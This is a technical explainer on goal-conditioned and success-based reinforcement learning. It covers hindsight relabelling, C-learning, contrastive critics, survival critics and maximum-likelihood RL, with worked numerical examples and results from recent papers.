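Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating the process with one fixed goal converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes took. By their formula, it takes eight rounds to choose the better action at least 99% of the time in the cup example, but 230 rounds in the example with two nearly equal actions.

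With several goals, repetition can make the policy worse. Suppose a hard shot sends a puck to a far zone 70% of the time and to a near zone 30% of the time. A soft shot reaches the near zone 40% of the time and otherwise stops short. At first, the agent correctly shoots hard for the far zone and softly for the near one, and it practises both equally often. Relabelling pools all of these shots, and 43% of those that reached the near zone were hard. After one round of imitation, the agent therefore shoots hard 43% of the time when it aims for the near zone, and its success rate there falls from 40% to about 36%. If each round uses only the latest attempts, the rate falls to 33% after the second round and approaches 30% as the agent comes to shoot hard almost every time.

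Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) explain the problem in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, which contains a larger version of this example. Imitation first averages the policies for all goals and then favours the actions that suit each goal. The second step improves on the average, but the result can still be worse than the policy the agent already had for that goal. Their correction also learns the average policy and divides out its effect. The median improvement was only 3% on the standard goal-reaching tasks, but it rose to 149% when the researchers skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals. The problem may therefore be hard to see on the standard tasks.

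### Step costs and long horizons

The reward in the box example penalizes the agent by 1 for each step until it reaches the goal. Without discounting, the total reward is minus the number of steps the agent spends away from the goal, so the best policy has the shortest average arrival time. If there is any chance that the agent never arrives, the average total is minus infinity.

With a discount and no limit on attempt length, the step cost ranks policies the same way as a reward of 1 on arrival. For the three-by-three grid with γ = 0.9, the shortest route has value −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71, which equals (0.729 − 1)/0.1. The same conversion works for every policy if the attempt ends on arrival.

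Discounting does change how an agent values uncertain arrival times. Suppose one route always takes ten steps, and another takes either one or 25 with equal probability. The second takes 13 steps on average, so an undiscounted step cost favours the first. But with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the second route has the higher value, 0.54 compared with 0.39.

Long tasks are difficult for both versions because of bootstrapping, which means training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. Errors in the estimate for a later state pass into the estimate for an earlier one. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, studied this with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a row of states, each with one correct action that moves the agent forward and one wrong action that sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1.

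With 512 states, the value at the start is about −511 and a wrong action there wastes only one step, so the agent has to distinguish two values that differ by 0.2%. If each backup adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the estimate at the start is off by about 5. An equal error in both actions' values would not change which is higher, but a neural network's errors are uneven and can easily reverse the order.

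Park and colleagues compared ordinary one-step backups with 64-step ones, which add up 64 observed rewards before using an estimate. This cuts the backups between the goal and the start from about 511 to eight. As they lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step agent got worse faster than the 64-step agent. Both agents fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

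They also tested four standard methods on four simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on one that involved rearranging eight cubes. Multi-step backups helped on many of the tasks. The researchers' own method, SHARSA, also splits the policy into one part that chooses an intermediate goal and another that carries out the movements. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but it did not fully solve them.

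A drawback of multi-step backups is that they include the rewards that followed the recorded actions, even if the current policy would have acted differently. If the agent took a detour in the recorded attempt, the value estimate includes the detour as if it were necessary. Relabelling makes this error more likely because the agent was often trying to reach a different goal. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method mostly assumes the data are nearly optimal over short stretches.

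Distant goals can remain hard to reach even without bootstrapping. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) uses a contrastive critic, which does not bootstrap. The policy receives the direction and distance to the goal in the critic's learned representation, because the straight line to a goal often runs through a wall. This raised the success rate on an easy pushing task from 4% to 55%. However, the rate was only 16% on the hardest maze for a four-legged robot, and a simulated humanoid reached the goal of a U-shaped maze in 8% of attempts after 100 million training steps. When the humanoid aimed for the final goal during training instead of places it had already visited, it never succeeded.

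## Estimating the probability of reaching a goal

Hindsight relabelling keeps the sparse reward and lets the agent learn more from each attempt. Another family of methods drops the reward and trains the critic to estimate how likely the agent is to be at the goal in the future. The critic learns this from the states that followed each action in the agent's attempts, so training needs no tolerance, distance function or success detector.

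### The occupancy measure

An agent can be at the goal at many different times, so "how likely" needs a definition. Suppose we draw a number of steps k at random, with probability (1 − γ) · γᵏ⁻¹, and look at where the agent is after k steps. The distribution of that state is the occupancy measure:

p₊(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ⁻¹ · p(sₖ = g | s, a)

The sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and sₖ is the state k steps after the agent takes action a in state s. With γ = 0.9, the next state gets a weight of 10%, the one after it 9%, and the average look-ahead is ten steps.

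Suppose the attempt on the three-by-three grid continues after the agent reaches the goal corner. An agent that takes the shortest route and then stays in the corner by pushing against the wall has an occupancy of 0.9³ = 0.729 at the goal. An agent that passes through the corner once and never returns has a tenth of that occupancy. Occupancy is therefore higher for an agent that reaches the goal early and stays there.

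It is also a Q-function. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward for a goal as the probability of reaching it on the next step, multiplied by 1 − γ:

r(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(s′ = g | s, a)

The action that leads to sₖ has an expected reward of (1 − γ) · p(sₖ = g | s, a), which is discounted by γᵏ⁻¹. Summing these terms over k gives the formula for p₊(g | s, a). Any method that estimates the occupancy measure therefore also estimates this Q-function, without having to compute a reward.

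In a continuous space, both quantities are densities, so they can be above zero even though an exact match never happens. Q-learning with hindsight relabelling also produces values above zero there, but they are not this density. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) points out that with a reward of 1 on arrival, Q-learning's values lie between 0 and 1, while a density can be any positive number. For example, if the states are the numbers from 0 to ½, any density over them must average 2. In the paper's experiments, the values that Q-learning assigned to all possible future states consistently added up to less than 1.

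### C-learning: telling future states from random ones

C-learning estimates the density indirectly, by training a classifier. Given a state, an action and a second state, the classifier predicts whether the second state came from the future of the first or was drawn at random from the data.

Suppose a robot holding a cup can move left or right, and the table gives the cup's position at a randomly chosen later time.

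| | Shelf | Table | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| After moving left | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After moving right | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Random state from all the data | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If the classifier sees equally many real and random future states, the best possible prediction (the Bayes-optimal one) that a state g is real is

C = p₊(g | s, a) / [p₊(g | s, a) + p(g)]

where p(g) is the share of g among random states. For the shelf, this gives 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 after moving left and 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 after moving right. The odds, C/(1 − C), are 4 and 2. They equal the density ratio p₊(g | s, a)/p(g), and since p(g) is the same for both actions, the agent can choose between them without knowing it.

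The simplest version takes real future states from recorded attempts, so it describes the policies that made those attempts. To learn about the current policy from old data, C-learning uses a recursion. The goal is either the next state or a state further ahead, so the odds w obey

w(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) · p(s′ = g | s, a)/p(g) + γ · E[w(s′, a′, g)]

This is a Bellman backup, with a′ drawn from the current policy conditioned on g. If the cup stays on the shelf once it is there, the odds for the shelf are 1/0.05 = 20. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2 + 18, which is also 20.

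The first term contains the dynamics, but the algorithm never computes it. For each stored transition, it trains the classifier on three examples:

- the actual next state, labelled as real, with a weight of 1 − γ;
- a random state g, labelled as random, with a weight of 1;
- the same random state, labelled as real, with a weight of γ times the classifier's current odds for g at the next state.

If the odds at the next state are 4, the random state counts as real with weight 3.6 and as random with weight 1, so the prediction moves towards 3.6/4.6 ≈ 0.78.

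In a continuous gridworld, the KL divergence between the true density and C-learning's predictions from old data was 14% lower than for Q-learning with relabelling. The derivation also suggests that, when relabelling in Q-learning, a fraction (1 + γ)/2 of the goals should be random states and the rest next states. For γ = 0.9, that means 95% random states. Q-learning did best close to the predicted fraction, and much worse when the fraction was too high or too low. On simulated robot tasks, C-learning matched the best relabelling methods and clearly beat them at manipulating objects with the Sawyer arm, although a hybrid of C-learning and its simpler version worked better on two of those tasks.

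### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Contrastive reinforcement learning also uses classification, but without the recursion. Two neural networks, called encoders, each produce a list of numbers. Encoder φ takes a state s and an action a, and encoder ψ takes a possible future state g. The critic's score is the dot product of the two lists, f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g). Training raises the score of positive pairs, in which g came later in the same attempt, and lowers the score of negative pairs, in which g came from elsewhere in the data. The policy then learns to choose actions that score highly for its goal.

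Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues mainly used a yes-or-no classifier like C-learning's, but later work mostly uses a loss called InfoNCE. It takes a batch of N positive pairs and treats each as a multiple-choice problem, in which the critic has to pick the real future state from all N in the batch:

loss = −log [ exp f(s, a, g₁) / Σ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) ]

Here g₁ is the real future state, and the sum runs over all N candidates.

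We can find the best scores with Bayes' rule. One candidate comes from p₊(g | s, a) and the others from p(g), so the probability that a given candidate is the real one is proportional to its density ratio, p₊(g | s, a)/p(g). The fraction inside the loss has to match these probabilities, which it does if

f(s, a, g) = log [p₊(g | s, a)/p(g)] − log c(s, a)

In the cup example, the density ratios after moving left are 4 for the shelf, 1 for the table and 0.67 for the floor. With one candidate of each kind, the critic should pick the shelf with probability 4/5.67 = 0.71. The table gives the logarithms of the ratios.

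| | Shelf | Table | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving left | 1.39 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Moving right | 0.69 | −0.92 | 0.44 |

The same critic therefore tells the agent to move left if the goal is the shelf and right if the goal is the floor.

The term c(s, a) can be any positive number, because adding a constant to every score for one state and action does not change the loss. If all the scores for moving right rise by 1, for example, the shelf scores 1.69 after moving right and 1.39 after moving left, so the agent wrongly moves right. Eysenbach and colleagues discourage such shifts by adding a small penalty on the squared logarithm of the sum in the loss. Another solution is to reverse the multiple-choice problem and train the critic to pick the state and action that led to a given future state. The arbitrary term then depends only on g and cannot change the ranking of actions.

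This critic avoids two of the errors that relabelling can cause. In the charging station example, where a short cut left the robot stuck 30% of the time, the station's occupancy is 0.70 for the short cut and 0.81 for the detour. The critic ranks the detour higher because attempts that got stuck lower the station's share of future states. In the puck example, where imitation drifted towards hard shots, the critic ranks the soft shot higher for the near zone because it succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 30% for the hard shot. This ranking doesn't depend on how often each shot occurs in the data.

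But the critic's estimates reflect how the policies that collected the data behaved on average, across all the goals they were pursuing. If the robot usually moved left on its way to the table, the critic gives that action a low score for reaching the shelf, even if moving left is also the best way to get there. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the policy improves, up to a small error, if training discards examples in which the policy would have acted very differently had its goal been the state it reached. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a perfect critic. Discarding examples could hurt performance in practice, so their main experiments keep them all. Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation, a later method, pairs the critic with an on-policy algorithm.

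Those experiments used five random seeds per task. Contrastive learning was the only method to solve the hardest task with state observations, moving an object from one bin to another. With camera images, it succeeded in fewer than half of the attempts at this task and at pushing a puck, but the other methods made no progress on either. In a maze where the goal was only a two-dimensional position, it did worse than a method that models the density directly. A density over two dimensions is much easier to model than one over a whole image.

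### Comparison with the outcome-driven backup

The outcome-driven reward is also based on the density of the goal as the next state, but it uses the logarithm of that density, which stays informative far from the goal. The density itself is almost zero there, so methods that estimate the probability of reaching a goal rely on recorded future states instead.

| | ODAC | C-learning | Contrastive learning |
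|---|---|---|---|
| What the critic estimates | A lower bound on a log-probability | A density ratio for the current policy | A log density ratio for the policies that collected the data |
| Bootstrapped | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learned dynamics model | Yes, one step ahead | No | No |
| Training signal uses a distance between coordinates | Yes, through the model's fixed width | No | No |

Without bootstrapping, errors cannot build up from one backup to the next, as they did in the combination lock. But each positive pair comes from a single attempt. If some attempts go from A to B and others from B to C, but none from A to C, an ideal contrastive critic gives C the lowest possible score at A. C-learning can combine the two kinds of attempt because its recursion passes the odds for C from B back to A.

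The last row of the table needs a qualification because the encoders still receive coordinates as inputs and may rely on them. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) plots the critic's scores in a maze where the agent must first walk away from the goal. A four-layer network gave high scores near the start, apparently because the goal was close in a straight line, even though a wall stood in between. With 64 layers, the scores followed the corridor.

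### Exploring with a single goal

If the agent has never been near the goal, the goal has never been a positive example, so the scores for that goal are guesses. This makes the results of Liu and colleagues hard to explain. Their only change to contrastive reinforcement learning was to have the agent aim for a single distant goal in every attempt. Besides the lid and peg tasks, they tested moving a block between bins and navigating a spiral maze. The first success came after an average of 9,329 attempts with the bins and 11,724 in the maze, where a random policy had failed 400,000 times.

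The agent no longer explored effectively when the researchers replaced the method's two encoders with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together. Training the policy only on the final goal, instead of on many goals from the data, also hurt performance, so specialising in one goal does not explain why the method works. Agents trained from different random seeds found different solutions. One pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, while another picked it up and dropped it gently.

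Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, propose an explanation in two parts. They scale all of the encoders' outputs to length 1 and assume that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow. The score for the goal is then

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = E[ψ(s₊) · ψ(g)]

where s₊ is a state drawn from the occupancy measure. Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is a discounted sum of rewards, where the reward for visiting a state is its similarity to the goal, ψ(s) · ψ(g). The agent therefore heads for states that look like the goal to the encoder. The assumption can hold only approximately, since the average of different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1.

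The second part explains why the agent doesn't get stuck at the first such state. At the start of training, the encoder gives all states nearly the same representation, so they all look like the goal. The component they share doesn't help the critic tell them apart, and because the representation's length is fixed, it leaves less room for differences that would. Training therefore removes this component from the representations of states the agent visits. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that the similarity of these states to the goal falls to zero under simplifying assumptions, including that the goal's representation stays fixed. Unvisited states still look like the goal, so the agent tries them next. Once it reaches the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for the states on the way there, and their similarity to it rises.

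The researchers tested this on simulated mazes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. For the puzzle, they replaced the neural networks with a table of one vector per state. Before the first success, the states the agent visited most became the least similar to the goal, and afterwards they became the most similar. When the table instead held a separate number for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much data. The exploration therefore seems to depend on the compressed vectors and does not require a neural network.

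They also changed the representations directly. When they gave a patch of a maze the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured through it, even in attempts that went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a room the opposite representation, the agent stayed out of it, which might be useful for safety.

The theory may also explain why a single goal worked better than a range of easy and hard ones. In a four-room maze, an agent that aimed for random goals did not lower the similarity of the states it visited often and explored poorly.

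One result fits less well. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent in a maze an unreachable goal, it moved towards the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. In the table-based version, an agent with an imaginary goal went on to visit all four rooms. A possible reason for the difference is that a neural network's representation of the goal changes along with those of nearby states, a case the proof excludes.

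### Deeper networks

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, because adding more has rarely helped. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained contrastive agents with up to 64 layers on ten simulated tasks. To keep training stable, they added shortcut connections between blocks of layers, normalised each layer's output and used Swish, a smooth activation function. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near the goal in seven of the tasks.

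| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Arm, hard bin picking | 38 | 219 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The humanoid's time at the goal in the big maze rose about a thousandfold, but the increase was that large mainly because the shallow network almost never got there. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. On open ground, a humanoid with a four-layer network fell or threw itself towards the target, while one with a 16-layer network walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, a 256-layer agent learned to vault over the wall, and performance improved further with 1,024 layers. Only the critic's encoders were that deep. The researchers kept the policy at 512 layers because its training became unstable.

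To find out why depth helps, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, which a third network collected. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when that third network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore seems to improve both exploration and what the agent learns from it.

Deeper networks do not help in every setting. Standard methods that bootstrap, including HER, did not improve beyond four layers. When contrastive agents learned from a fixed dataset, increasing depth from four to 64 layers made performance much worse in two of three environments and slightly better in the third. This fits the idea that much of the benefit of depth comes from exploration.

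Adding layers also lengthens training, from about three hours with four layers to 134 hours with 1,024 in the humanoid's U-shaped maze. In both humanoid mazes, SAC with a sparse reward and a standard network did about as well as the 64-layer contrastive agent, in less than a fifth of the training time.

### Several agents with one goal

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to teams. Each agent sees only its own surroundings, but the positive examples are outcomes the whole team later reached. All agents share one policy and one critic.

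The main test was a set of battles modelled on the video game StarCraft II, with five random seeds each. The goal was to reduce the enemy units' total health to zero. Two standard multi-agent methods, IPPO and MAPPO, received a reward of 1 for winning. In the battle with three units on each side, the contrastive team won about three times as often as MAPPO, and IPPO never won. In the other four battles, the contrastive team won some games, while IPPO and MAPPO won none. In one of these four, it reached a 60% win rate within five million steps, while MASER and LAGMA, two methods designed for sparse rewards, almost never won. Before its first win in that battle, the contrastive team had tried several strategies, such as standing still and shooting at approaching enemies.

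The comparison somewhat favors the contrastive method, though, because total enemy health measures progress. The contrastive critic trains on every value the team reaches, so long before a win, it can learn which actions lower that total. The other methods received no signal until they won. Nimonkar and colleagues had also removed the bonuses for damaging enemies that those methods' designers had used when testing them. They report that their own method still works with a less specific goal, but they acknowledge that how a designer encodes a goal can affect learning.

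They also treated single robots as teams, with a separate agent for each limb. On two of the tasks, these teams learned faster than a single agent controlling all the joints, perhaps because each limb's agent had fewer combinations of movements to search.

### Long tasks and the 2026 methods

Contrastive agents still struggle with long tasks, even with deep networks. The humanoid with a 64-layer network spent only 16% of its time at the goal of the U-shaped maze. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard et al., 2026) attributes the difficulty to the InfoNCE loss, which treats every other state in the batch as a negative, including states nearly the same as the positive one. The loss therefore spreads the representations out evenly, which can destroy the structure an agent needs to plan a long route.

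Their critic predicts the arrival time instead, using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. For each future step, the critic estimates the hazard, which is the probability that the agent arrives at that step given that it has not arrived before. If the hazard is 0.2 at every step, the probability of first arriving at the third step is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. An attempt that ends after three steps without arriving is also useful, because the critic should give that event a high probability, here 0.8³ = 0.512. The discounted step cost follows from these probabilities:

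Q(s, a) = −Σ γᵗ · p(not arrived by step t)

The outcome-driven backup and the survival critic split the arrival time into the same chain of yes-or-no events. In the outcome-driven backup, the agent infers the probability of "not yet" by assuming that it succeeds. The survival critic learns this probability from the arrivals and failures in the data, without bootstrapping or a dynamics model. But the designer again has to choose a tolerance that defines arrival.

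A policy that minimises arrival time gains nothing by slowing down, and the simulated humanoid lunged at the target and fell over. The researchers therefore changed the event from reaching the goal once to being there for several consecutive steps. With this change, a 32-layer survival critic matched contrastive agents with up to 64 layers on manipulation tasks. On long locomotion tasks with a robot that is already stable, such as the four-legged Ant in a maze, it spent two to eight times as long at the goal.

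Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, keep the contrastive loss and split long tasks into stages. They place all representations on a sphere and learn a rotation that represents one stage. The agent finds the number of rotations that brings the current state closest to the goal, and uses the points in between as intermediate goals. On a circle, for example, if one stage were a 30-degree turn and the goal were 90 degrees away, the agent would plan three stages with intermediate goals at 30 and 60 degrees. A formula gives the intermediate goals, so the agent needs no extra network or search to find them.

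This agent learned from scratch to build towers of up to eight cubes, without rewards or demonstrations. Two established methods that reward an agent for finding unfamiliar states never succeeded in a billion steps. Using the same number of stages for every task made the results substantially worse.

The derivation assumes that the representations are spread evenly over the sphere. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues blame this even spread for failures on long tasks. It may hurt an agent that goes straight for a distant goal but help one that plans in stages, though neither paper tests this directly.

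## Likelihood of success versus expected reward

An agent that can estimate its chance of success still needs an objective. Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which equals the probability of success if success earns 1 and failure earns 0. Outcome-driven methods use the logarithm of a probability and usually add a penalty for departing from an action prior. Taking the logarithm does not change which policy is most successful on a single task, but it can matter a great deal when one policy has to learn many tasks of unequal difficulty.

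### Translating between outcomes and rewards

Rudner and colleagues turned an outcome into a reward. Levine's tutorial started with a reward r and treated exp(r) as the probability of an event at each step. With the dynamics held fixed, inferring actions given that the event occurs at every step is the same problem as maximising r with a KL penalty. Subtracting the reward's upper limit keeps r from being positive, but it also penalises every step, which changes the task if attempts differ in length.

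The scale of the rewards does not affect which policy maximises expected reward, but it does affect the policy that inference produces. Suppose two actions earn 0 and −1, and the prior treats them equally. The posterior policy then favours the first by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Doubling both rewards raises the factor to about 7.4. If the event that inference conditions on is real, its probabilities determine the scale; otherwise, the designer has to choose it.

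Toussaint and Storkey's translation rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and uses each one directly as a probability, so expected reward becomes the probability of an event. Either translation works for any bounded reward, so these equivalences do not show that one objective is better than the other. They also do not fix a badly designed reward, because the mistake carries over to the probability of the event.

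### Three different aims

Descriptions of these methods often treat three different aims as the same: matching the posterior policy, maximising the probability of success, and maximising the logarithm of that probability.

As the cup example showed, matching the posterior under a fixed prior does not usually give the most successful policy. Rudner and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the log-probability that an agent following the prior achieves the outcome (Theorem 1). This log-probability is easy to confuse with the learned policy's chance of success, but it does not depend on that policy. Raising the bound therefore only brings the policy closer to the posterior. With a fixed arrival time, the bound also lies below the logarithm of the policy's own success rate, so a high bound guarantees a minimum success rate, but another policy may still succeed more often.

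Maximising the probability of success and maximising its logarithm give the same policy if there is one task and one start state, because the logarithm always rises with the probability. With several tasks, each objective is an average over tasks, and different policies can maximise the two averages.

Suppose a robot has to open jars of two equally common kinds that it cannot tell apart. Twisting opens only the first kind, 80% of the time, and prising opens only the second, 40% of the time. The robot opens the most jars, 40% overall, if it always twists. But it then never opens the second kind, so the logarithm of its success probability, averaged over the two kinds, is minus infinity. That average is highest when the robot twists half the time and prises the other half, which opens 40% of the first kind and 20% of the second, or 30% overall.

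Using the logarithm thus lowers average success somewhat but avoids complete failure at any task. If the robot could tell the jars apart and learn a separate action for each, both objectives would again have the same optimum. A large neural network may be close to this, in which case the choice of objective mainly affects which tasks the network learns first and whether it ever learns the hard ones.

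### How much weight hard tasks receive

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a single check at the end, such as maths problems with a known answer. Let p be the policy's success rate on one task. Training adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction of the gradient, written ∇, which shows how the objective changes with each parameter. Expected reward has the gradient ∇p, while the log-likelihood of success has

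∇log p = (1/p) · ∇p

For any one task, both objectives have gradients in the same direction, but the likelihood objective multiplies the gradient by 1/p. The table compares the weights on ∇p, including those of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models. GRPO makes several attempts at each task and divides the rewards by their standard deviation.

| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO | Likelihood, 16 attempts | Exact likelihood |
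|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

GRPO gives a task that the model almost always solves as much weight as one that it almost never solves.

A task with a large weight can still get a small update, because ∇p is often tiny for hard tasks. Suppose a policy chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the right one. Then ∇p = p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for a success rate of 0.01 and 0.25 for a success rate of 0.5. Under expected reward, the harder task therefore gets an update about 25 times smaller. Under likelihood, the harder task gets the larger update, 0.99 compared with 0.5. If training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, going from 1% to 50% success takes about seven times as long as going from 50% to 90%. If it follows the exact gradient of likelihood, going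 from 1% to 50% takes about half as long as going from 50% to 90%.

Tajwar and colleagues also write the logarithm as a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. The probability that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so differentiating the series gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ · ∇pass@2 + ⅓ · ∇pass@3 + …

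The k-th term adds (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ to the weight, where p is the success rate. Expected reward keeps only the first term. For a success rate of 0.5, the weight is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which quickly approaches 2. For a success rate of 0.01, the terms shrink so slowly that it takes about 300 of them to reach 95.

The MaxRL algorithm needs only a small change to standard code. Like ordinary methods, it makes N attempts at a task and adjusts the policy to make the successful ones more probable, but it divides the summed adjustment by the number of successes instead of by N. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, that attempt gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/16. If eight succeed, each gets 1/8 instead of 1/16.

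If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. At a success rate of 0.01, 16 attempts include at least one success 14.9% of the time, so the average weight is 0.149 × 100 = 14.9. This equals the sum of the first 16 terms of the series. In most methods, extra attempts only reduce the noise in the updates, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to likelihood. The version used in the experiments subtracts the average reward to reduce noise and skips tasks without a success. This removes one more term from the series and lowers the weight to 14.0.

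### Results on mazes and maths problems

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also train on the exact likelihood. An untrained classifier guesses the right category about 0.1% of the time. After 1,500 steps of training on expected reward, its success rate was still below 0.3%. With 1,024 or more attempts per image, MaxRL performed about as well as training on the exact likelihood.

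In the next experiment, a network with about three million parameters learned to solve 17-by-17 mazes written as text, with a new set of mazes at every training step. It first copied some correct solutions so that its success rate would not start at zero. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts per maze than RLOO, a standard expected-reward method, did with 128. MaxRL with 16 attempts also did better than GRPO with 128.

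The researchers also trained a language model with 360 million parameters on GSM8K, a fixed set of school maths problems, for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt scores after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly at first but overtook them after about 30 passes. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved. For comparison, it includes PKPO, which directly optimises the chance of at least one success in a chosen number of attempts, here 16.

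| Method | Maze, 1 attempt | Maze, 256 attempts | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, MaxRL's lead over GRPO is about four points with one attempt but almost 35 points with 1,024. GRPO had pushed most training problems towards a success rate of either 0 or 1, while the rates stayed spread out under MaxRL. Further attempts rarely help with a problem that the model almost never solves.

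The largest experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and about 50,000 maths problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with a single attempt per problem. With many attempts, it beat both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same chance of at least one correct answer.

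These savings assume a check that always picks out the correct answer. Computer-checked proofs come close, but for many questions a user would not know which attempt to trust. A faulty check could also do more damage in training, because MaxRL gives full weight to a lone success on a hard task even if the check accepted it by mistake.

MaxRL as published handles only success-or-failure rewards and learns only from attempts by the current policy. It therefore cannot reuse old data as ODAC and hindsight relabelling do, which makes it less suitable for real robots. The MaxRL paper lists graded rewards, off-policy data and tasks with several rounds of interaction as future work.

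### Working with limited attempts

With 16 attempts per task, MaxRL gives a task with a 1% success rate a weight of 14, compared with 100 under exact likelihood. A task with a 50% success rate keeps almost all of its weight of 2. The harder task therefore counts seven times as much as the easier one, instead of 50 times.

*SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by moving attempts from easy tasks to hard ones until each task keeps the same share of its exact weight. With 32 attempts across the two tasks, the formula assigns about 30.6 to the harder task and 1.4 to the easier one, and both keep about 26% of their exact weight. In practice, the method rounds these numbers, keeps them within set limits and estimates the success rates from earlier passes through the data.

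On image classification with an average of 128 attempts, the method's updates had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the exact likelihood gradient, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.43 for MaxRL. The method also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model's chance of solving a problem from the BeyondAIME benchmark within 512 attempts by seven percentage points.

However, getting closer to exact likelihood is not always an improvement. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) considers all weights of the form p^(−γ), where γ is here an exponent instead of a discount. Setting γ = 0 gives expected reward and γ = 1 gives likelihood, while larger values favour hard tasks even more. The paper's purely theoretical analysis shows that the best γ depends on how one measures performance, how easily each task's success rate responds to training and how noisy the updates are.

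For instance, if the measure is average success with one attempt, its gradient is the gradient of expected reward, so expected reward gives the best direction for any single small step. MaxRL's higher single-attempt scores must therefore come from something else. Rare successes may gradually become common enough to learn from, as in the log-odds example. Larger steps could also explain part of the gain, since Zheng points out that changing the weights also changes the size of the updates, and the maze experiments used the same learning rate for every method.

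### Graded rewards

Many outcomes are matters of degree, such as how fast a program runs. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend MaxRL to such cases by treating every reward level as its own success event. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method, TailRL, maximises

∫ log P(reward > τ) dτ

where the threshold τ runs from 0 to 1. Without the logarithm, this integral would be the expected reward. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, all thresholds describe the same event and TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

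Suppose three of four attempts earn a reward of 0.2 and the fourth earns 1. All four exceed every threshold below 0.2, so they split that 0.2 of credit equally and get 0.05 each. Only the fourth exceeds the thresholds between 0.2 and 1, so it also gets the remaining 0.8. Its total is 0.85, which is 17 times as much as each of the others gets. Ordinary expected-reward training would give it five times as much.

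*Multimodal Generative Quantum Circuit Optimization with Verifier-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler extension, maximising the logarithm of the mean reward. This divides all rewards for a task by their mean, so hard tasks count for more, but the best of the four attempts still counts only five times as much as the others.

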